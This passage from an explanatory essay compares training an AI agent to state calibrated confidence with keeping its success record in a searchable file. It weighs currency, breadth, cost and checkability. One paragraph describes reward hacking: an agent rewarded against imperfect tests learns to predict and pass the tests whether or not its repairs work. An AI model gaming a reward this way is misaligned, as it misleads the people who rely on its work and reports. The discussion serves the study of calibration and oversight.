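This method addresses the fixed-point problem during training, because the model's stated confidence has to keep up with its improving ability. Damani and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason the skill transfers to other datasets. But this correction stops when training ends, and a new tool or prompt can then change the model's success rate without changing its confidence.

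These experiments don't show that the method works for long agent tasks. A model gets a result after each answer to a short question, but a repair may take dozens of tool calls to produce one result. That result may also be wrong. If the company's tests pass 60 per cent of an agent's repairs but only 46 per cent are correct, the agent earns the highest reward by stating 60 per cent. The reward would teach it to predict the tests, and also to pass them whether or not its repairs worked.

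### Weights or a file

Training and lookup differ in how quickly they incorporate new evidence, what they cover, how much they cost and how easy they are to check.

| | Record in a file | Record trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Currency | Includes each new attempt at once | Stays the same until the next round of training |
| Breadth | Needs entries for similar tasks | Mostly limited to the kinds of question in the training |
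| Cost | A search and extra reading for each forecast | New measurements and training for each round |
| Checking | Someone can trace a forecast to its entries | Someone has to test the forecasts on new tasks |

A file is easier to keep up to date than a model's weights. If the calendar service renames a field, the company can mark the older attempts in the file as out of date the same day. If the model was trained on those attempts, the company can't pick them out of the weights, and the agent may go on expecting success until the company retrains it.

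The evidence on breadth doesn't allow a fair comparison between showing a model its record and training it on that record. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, showing models their measured rates raised the average correlation between their predictions and behaviour by 0.15, while training on rates raised it by at most 0.04. But the models shown a record saw figures from the same evaluation they had to predict, while the finetuned models had learned from different questions. Training could be more useful when the record contains nothing similar to the new task, as the results with calibration rewards suggest.

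Training is likely to cost more for an agent that does long tasks. Measuring 50 kinds of task with 100 attempts each takes 5,000 attempts, and another round needs 5,000 more from the new model. A file can be built from the results of work the agent does anyway. After training, though, the agent can forecast without searching a record or filling its context with old cases, which saves money if it forecasts very often.

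If a forecast based on the file is wrong, the company can inspect the entries behind it, see which evidence caused the mistake, and correct a false verdict. It can't do this for a forecast from the weights, which comes with no list of sources, though it can still score both kinds of forecast on new tasks.

Lookup can have a fixed-point problem too, because showing an agent its record can change the behaviour the record describes. An agent that reads that it gives in to 40 per cent of objections may start to give in less often, or may try to match the figure. The company can avoid this by having a separate program forecast the agent's behaviour from the record, without showing the record to the agent. This shouldn't make the forecast less accurate, since models predict from other models' records about as well as from their own.

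The company can also combine the two methods by training the agent to state its confidence honestly and keeping its success rates in a file. But finetuning makes the old record less useful, including the part used for training. If finetuning typically shifts a success rate near 50 per cent by about 5 points, as it shifted Gemma's behaviour, even a very large old record is only as informative as about 100 new attempts. If the typical shift is 27 points, as with Llama, the old record is only as informative as two or three.
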